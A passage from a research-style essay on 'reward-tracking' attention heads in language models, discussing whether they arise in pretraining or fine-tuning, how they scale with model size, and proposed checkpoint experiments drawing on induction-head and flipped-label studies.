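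Filtering would miss some scored documents, because no search for labels such as "score" or "votes" would find them all. Researchers should report how many remain in a hand-checked sample. They would also need to train each model several times with different random starting weights, and could compare the number and strength of the heads but not their positions.

Researchers could fine-tune each of these models twice on the same supervised examples, once with scored contexts and once without. If fine-tuning alone can produce the heads, they should appear after fine-tuning with scored contexts even in the model whose pretraining contained no scored documents. If pretraining mainly makes the heads easier to learn, the model pretrained on extra logs should form them after fewer examples, which would mean that neither stage is the sole origin.

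An experiment that needs less compute could start from the Olmo 3 checkpoint at the end of pretraining. Researchers could run a shortened midtraining stage twice, once with the original mixture and once without the instructions and worked solutions, and measure the heads after each run. This would be the best test of the midtraining problem, because the two models would share nearly all of their training history, and each head in one could be compared with the head of the same number in the other.

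### Outcomes and what they would support

The conclusions below assume that the scores are in random order, every model gets the same prompt, and the heads were chosen using prompts other than those used for the measurement.

| Outcome | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The heads stop following scores in both base and tuned models once the order is random | The reported heads mostly track position, so there is little to explain |
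| Heads follow scores at the end of pretraining, before midtraining | They are present early, and mostly ordinary text was enough in that model |
| Heads first follow scores during midtraining | They are present in the base model, but its ordinary text may not have been enough |
| Heads first follow scores during supervised tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning produced the response to scores |
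| The base model's heads follow scores only in logs, and the tuned model's also do so in chat prompts | Fine-tuning changed when the heads are active |
| The same heads qualify in both models, and the base model's outputs work equally well in the tuned model | Pretraining, possibly including midtraining, produced the heads that matter later |
| The same heads qualify, but exchanging their outputs removes most of the effect of scores | The heads existed earlier, and fine-tuning changed what they receive or pass on |
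| Different heads qualify, and only the newer ones affect the output | Fine-tuning produced the behaviour, even though the base model had reward-tracking heads |
| Removing scored documents from pretraining prevents the heads, and adding attempt logs produces them | Scored documents train the heads directly |
| The heads form without scored documents | General number-comparison and copying parts are enough |
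| No small model forms the heads, even with extra attempt logs | None, because the models or the corpus may be too small |

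## When in training, and at what size, the heads appear

Larger models seem to track scores somewhat better than smaller ones, but no size stands out as the point where reward-tracking heads first appear. Kaneko and Baldwin measured only finished models, so their results don't show when in training the heads form. The best clues about timing come from induction heads, which researchers have followed through training, and those about size come from prompts whose labels contradict what a model has already learned.

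### Two sizes in each family

Kaneko and Baldwin tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Olmo 3. The table compares the models' Score Extraction Indices (SEIs) with the effect of scores on output probabilities.

| Measure | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest SEI | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mean SEI | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Share of counted heads above 0.6 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
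| Score-probability correlation, GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Change in correlation after halving the high-SEI heads | −35% | −42% | −31% | −38% |

In both families, the score-probability correlation is 0.12 to 0.14 higher in the larger model on all four tasks, but the share of high-SEI heads barely changes. Olmo3-32B has 22 heads with an SEI above 0.6. It would have 18 if its share were the same as Olmo3-7B's, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

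The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, has seven heads with an SEI above 0.6, so these results don't show that the heads appear only above a certain size. Across the five models in order of size, the highest SEI goes from 0.65 to 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.79, or about 0.11 for every tenfold increase in parameters. That looks gradual, but the models come from three families with different training data, and two sizes per family are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise.

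Fine-tuning may also have raised the SEI more in the larger models, in which case their base models might not differ at all.

The highest SEI is a particularly poor guide to the effect of size, because larger models have more heads. Kaneko and Baldwin counted 640 heads in Llama3-70B and 256 in Llama3-8B. If all 896 SEIs came from the same distribution regardless of model size, the larger model would still have the highest one 71% of the time (640/896).

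The extra heads could account for much of the difference in maximum SEI. For a normal distribution with Llama3-8B's mean SEI and share of heads above 0.6, the expected maximum is about 0.07 higher with 640 heads than with 256, which matches the whole gap between the two Llama models. But the same distribution gives an expected maximum of about 0.89 for Llama3-8B, far above the actual 0.72, so the real distribution has a thinner upper tail and the extra heads probably explain less than 0.07. Having more heads doesn't by itself raise the mean SEI, which is 0.03 higher in the larger model of each family.

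Listing the examples from worst to best is also a problem because a model's preference for recent text may change with size. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how base models of three to four billion parameters label a sentence after reading labelled examples. They found about two dozen heads that push against whichever label came last, and disabling these heads left the model biased towards that label. If larger models balance these tendencies differently, a sorted list could raise their SEI even if they read the scores no better.

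### What a threshold does to gradual growth

Counting heads above a fixed threshold can make gradual growth look sudden. Suppose a model has 12 heads whose SEIs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the mean SEI rises by 0.05 each time the model doubles in size.

| Doublings | Average SEI of the 12 heads | Expected number above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
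| 2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 11.7 |

The average shows nothing special between the second and fourth doublings, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the heads appear there. The same problem would arise if the rows were checkpoints from one training run.

Counting only the heads above a threshold can also miss growth in SEI. In Llama 3, the larger model has a higher mean and maximum SEI, but almost the same share of heads above 0.6. That share is doubtful anyway because Kaneko and Baldwin's totals don't match the actual number of heads in most of the models.

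### Induction heads form early

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the additional context helps. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training.

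The window and the final 0.4 nats were similar across many model sizes, except in the one-layer model, which formed no induction heads and developed little in-context learning. So the best-studied example of a head forming in pretraining changes sharply with training time but, above one layer, changes little with model size.

Nearly all the models read the same tokens in the same order, so something in that text could explain why the timing agrees across sizes. However, Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on another dataset and saw the change develop in the same way. They also found no scheduled change in the learning rate or similar settings that could explain it.

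Architecture partly determines when the window comes. An induction head has to find a token by what came before it, which normally takes two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement by letting each head mix the key at one position with the key at the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $a$ is a number the model learns for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and earlier in deeper ones. The need to coordinate two layers therefore seems to delay induction heads. Reward-tracking heads would face a similar delay, since they also have to combine information from separate tokens.

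In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the window came 1–2% of the way through training. Modern training runs are much longer. If the window fell at the same number of tokens in Olmo 3, it would end within the first 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens, leaving almost all of pretraining for reward-tracking heads to form.

Reward-tracking heads could form in that time without visibly changing overall in-context learning. The 0.4 nats is an average over all kinds of text, and scored attempts are presumably a tiny part of it. Olsson and colleagues similarly point out that even the emergence of arithmetic would have only a microscopic effect on the training loss. Researchers would have to measure the heads directly.

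### In-context learning that fades

A head that forms during pretraining may not last to the end. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the handwritten-character experiment described earlier, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. The model first relied on the labels in its context, then gradually switched to memorised ones, even though its training loss was still falling.

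Depth made no consistent difference. An 18-layer model reached a lower peak of in-context learning than a 12-layer one, but the ability faded at a similar rate in both. More character classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. A moderately skewed distribution of characters delayed both the peak and the decline, while an extreme skew prevented in-context learning. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the fading.

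Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that the two strategies also help each other. They found that the strategy that eventually takes over is a hybrid that uses both memorised labels and the context, and that it shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless this slower strategy was developing at the same time. They also found a setup in which in-context learning persists.

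Something similar could happen with scores. Early in training, a model might need the scores in a tuning log to predict which setting the engineer will try next. Later, it might have learned enough about tuning to predict the next setting without the scores. The reward-tracking heads could then weaken or change function, and a researcher who measured only the finished base model would wrongly conclude that they had never formed.

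Score reading is probably less likely to fade than label copying. The experiment had only 32,000 images, so even with one sequence per step, each image would have been the test item more than 1,500 times, giving a model ample opportunity to memorise it. Most tuning logs on the web presumably appear only a few times, and a score of 73 belongs to a different attempt in each one. The steady 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues measured also suggests that language models don't generally lose in-context learning, though a loss confined to scored text would hardly affect that average.

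### Copying and number comparison should come first

If reward-tracking heads reuse general parts for copying and number comparison, they should not work until both parts do. Let $t_C$ be the point in training when a model can copy from its context, $t_N$ the point when it can compare numbers, and $t_R$ the point when it can use scores to choose an earlier attempt. The reuse hypothesis then predicts

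$$t_R \ge \max(t_C, t_N)$$

Copying and number comparison can both develop gradually. If copying works on 95% of prompts, number comparison works on 20%, and the two succeed independently, then both work on 19% of prompts. When number comparison reaches 60%, both work on 57%. Because copying develops so early, reward tracking should improve closely in step with number comparison, or lag behind it if the model also needs time to connect the two.

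It would count against the hypothesis if a checkpoint had reward-tracking heads but couldn't complete the passage about the three towns. In that case, the model might have learned from scored documents that "5 stars" goes with good things, without learning to compare numbers in general. Finding the expected order would support the hypothesis only weakly, since most abilities develop after copying.

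Changing when one part develops would be a stronger test. Researchers could train small models with the mixed keys that Olsson and colleagues used, which make copying develop earlier. If number comparison is the bottleneck, reward-tracking heads should appear at about the same time as they do without mixed keys. Splitting all numbers into single digits might change when number comparison develops, and the heads should then appear correspondingly earlier or later.

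### Flipped labels and model size

Some of the best-known evidence on size comes from experiments with labels rather than scores. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews labeled "negative" and vice versa, but marked the models' answers against the original labels. A model's accuracy therefore stays the same if it ignores the flipped examples and falls below 50% if it follows them.

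With 16 examples per class, all with flipped labels, small models stayed near their usual accuracy or fell to about chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually gave the flipped answer. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override learned meanings as they get larger.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so its result can't be compared with the others by size. PaLM allows the cleanest comparison because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data and procedure.

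Instruction tuning seems to have helped PaLM learn from the context when the labels had no useful meaning, but made it less likely to follow labels that contradicted their meaning. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did better than PaLM when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But Flan-PaLM never scored below chance, even when every label was flipped.

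This may not be true of all instruction tuning. Text-davinci-002, which belongs to the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, followed flipped labels well. Wei and colleagues did not compare that family with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

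Scores may behave the same way. An inverted score on a Python program resembles a flipped label, because the model can often detect that the program is good. A score on an output whose quality is hard to judge is more like an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". Instruction tuning could reduce the effect of scores on programs and increase it on outputs that are hard to judge, so a comparison of base and tuned models should include both kinds of task.

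Model size could also help explain why inverted scores did so little harm in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. The open models they tested had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and they did not test any model above 100 billion. If scores work like labels, inverted scores should mislead much larger models more.

### Newer tests of flipped labels

In later studies, small models also often have trouble with flipped labels, but the results don't support a fixed minimum size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews was 47.4% with eight flipped examples, compared with 92.5% with correct ones. The flipped examples clearly influenced the model but did not make it reverse its answers consistently.

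A size limit measured with eight examples may partly reflect the number of examples, and more examples might have lowered it. One flipped example reduced accuracy on the sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight reduced it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for tasks with two labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

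*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a direct counterexample. All the models in its label-flipping experiment learned the flipped tasks, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of the models were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. Models can therefore follow the context without attention heads, so plotting behaviour against model size can't replace measuring the heads themselves.

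Gao and Gao come closest to those measurements. They found the same parts of a labelling circuit at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one model family. The larger the model, the more it favoured the flipped label. They measured this by the difference in log-probability between the two labels, which can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. For example, if the difference in favour of the flipped label were −0.4 nats in a small model, −0.1 in a medium one and 0.2 in a large one, it would rise steadily, but only the large model would answer with the flipped label.

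This could explain some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues report. With unrelated labels, PaLM stayed near guessing on one reasoning task at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did much better at 540 billion. Accuracy alone can't show whether the smaller models were already moving towards the right label.

A model that follows wrong labels also isn't necessarily better at learning. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory that small models concentrate on the most important features, while larger ones use more features and are more easily distracted by noise. If so, a large model might respond more strongly to random scores without making better use of true ones. A size comparison should therefore test whether true scores improve the output, as well as whether false scores change it.

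### Measuring a growth curve

To find out when the heads appear, researchers could measure every head at many checkpoints in base models of several sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. Five or six sizes would be much better than two. Olmo 3 has a long series of public checkpoints, but its 7B and 32B models alone can't show the shape of the trend across model sizes.

The checkpoints should be close together early in training. Induction heads formed within one doubling of the number of training tokens, and a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens would miss that window. Saving each checkpoint at 25% more tokens than the last would give about three per doubling, or about 50 between 100 million and 5.9 trillion tokens.

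Each prompt should list the attempts in random order, each with its true score. With 400 prompts of eight attempts each, the chance variation in a head's average SEI would be about 0.02, small enough that gradual changes would be detectable.

Instead of counting heads above 0.6, researchers could use the average SEI of the top 1% of heads:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{|H_t|} \sum_{h \in H_t} \text{SEI}_h(t)$$

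Here $H_t$ is the top 1% of heads at checkpoint $t$. Using a percentage prevents larger models from scoring higher just because they have more heads. As in the comparison of base and tuned models, researchers would choose these heads using half of the prompts and calculate $G$ from the other half. Choosing the heads again at each checkpoint would catch any that form and later fade.

Because $G$ is an average, it will rise smoothly if 20 heads each start tracking scores abruptly but at different times. Researchers should therefore plot the individual heads too.

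Researchers would also need to know whether the heads affect the output. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads help resolve ambiguous words, combined several measures into a continuous index for each head in a 410-million-parameter model. One measure was how closely changes in the head's attention followed changes in the model's performance over pretraining. Most heads had a low index, and only a handful had a very high one. For scores, researchers could compare changes in each head's SEI with changes in how much true scores raise the probability of a better continuation. They should use changes between neighbouring checkpoints, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate overall.

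Some of the effect may come from many weak heads. In the labelling circuit that Gao and Gao studied, about 90 heads read the labels, and no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer. If score reading works the same way, the effect of scores on the output could grow without any single head having a large effect. Disabling progressively larger groups of heads at each checkpoint would show how many heads the effect depends on.

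Researchers should compare model sizes both at the same number of training tokens and at the same training loss, because a larger model usually reaches a given loss after fewer tokens. If the larger model's heads track scores better at equal tokens but not at equal loss, size mainly makes the heads appear sooner. If they still track scores better at equal loss, size improves score tracking specifically, beyond its effect on loss.
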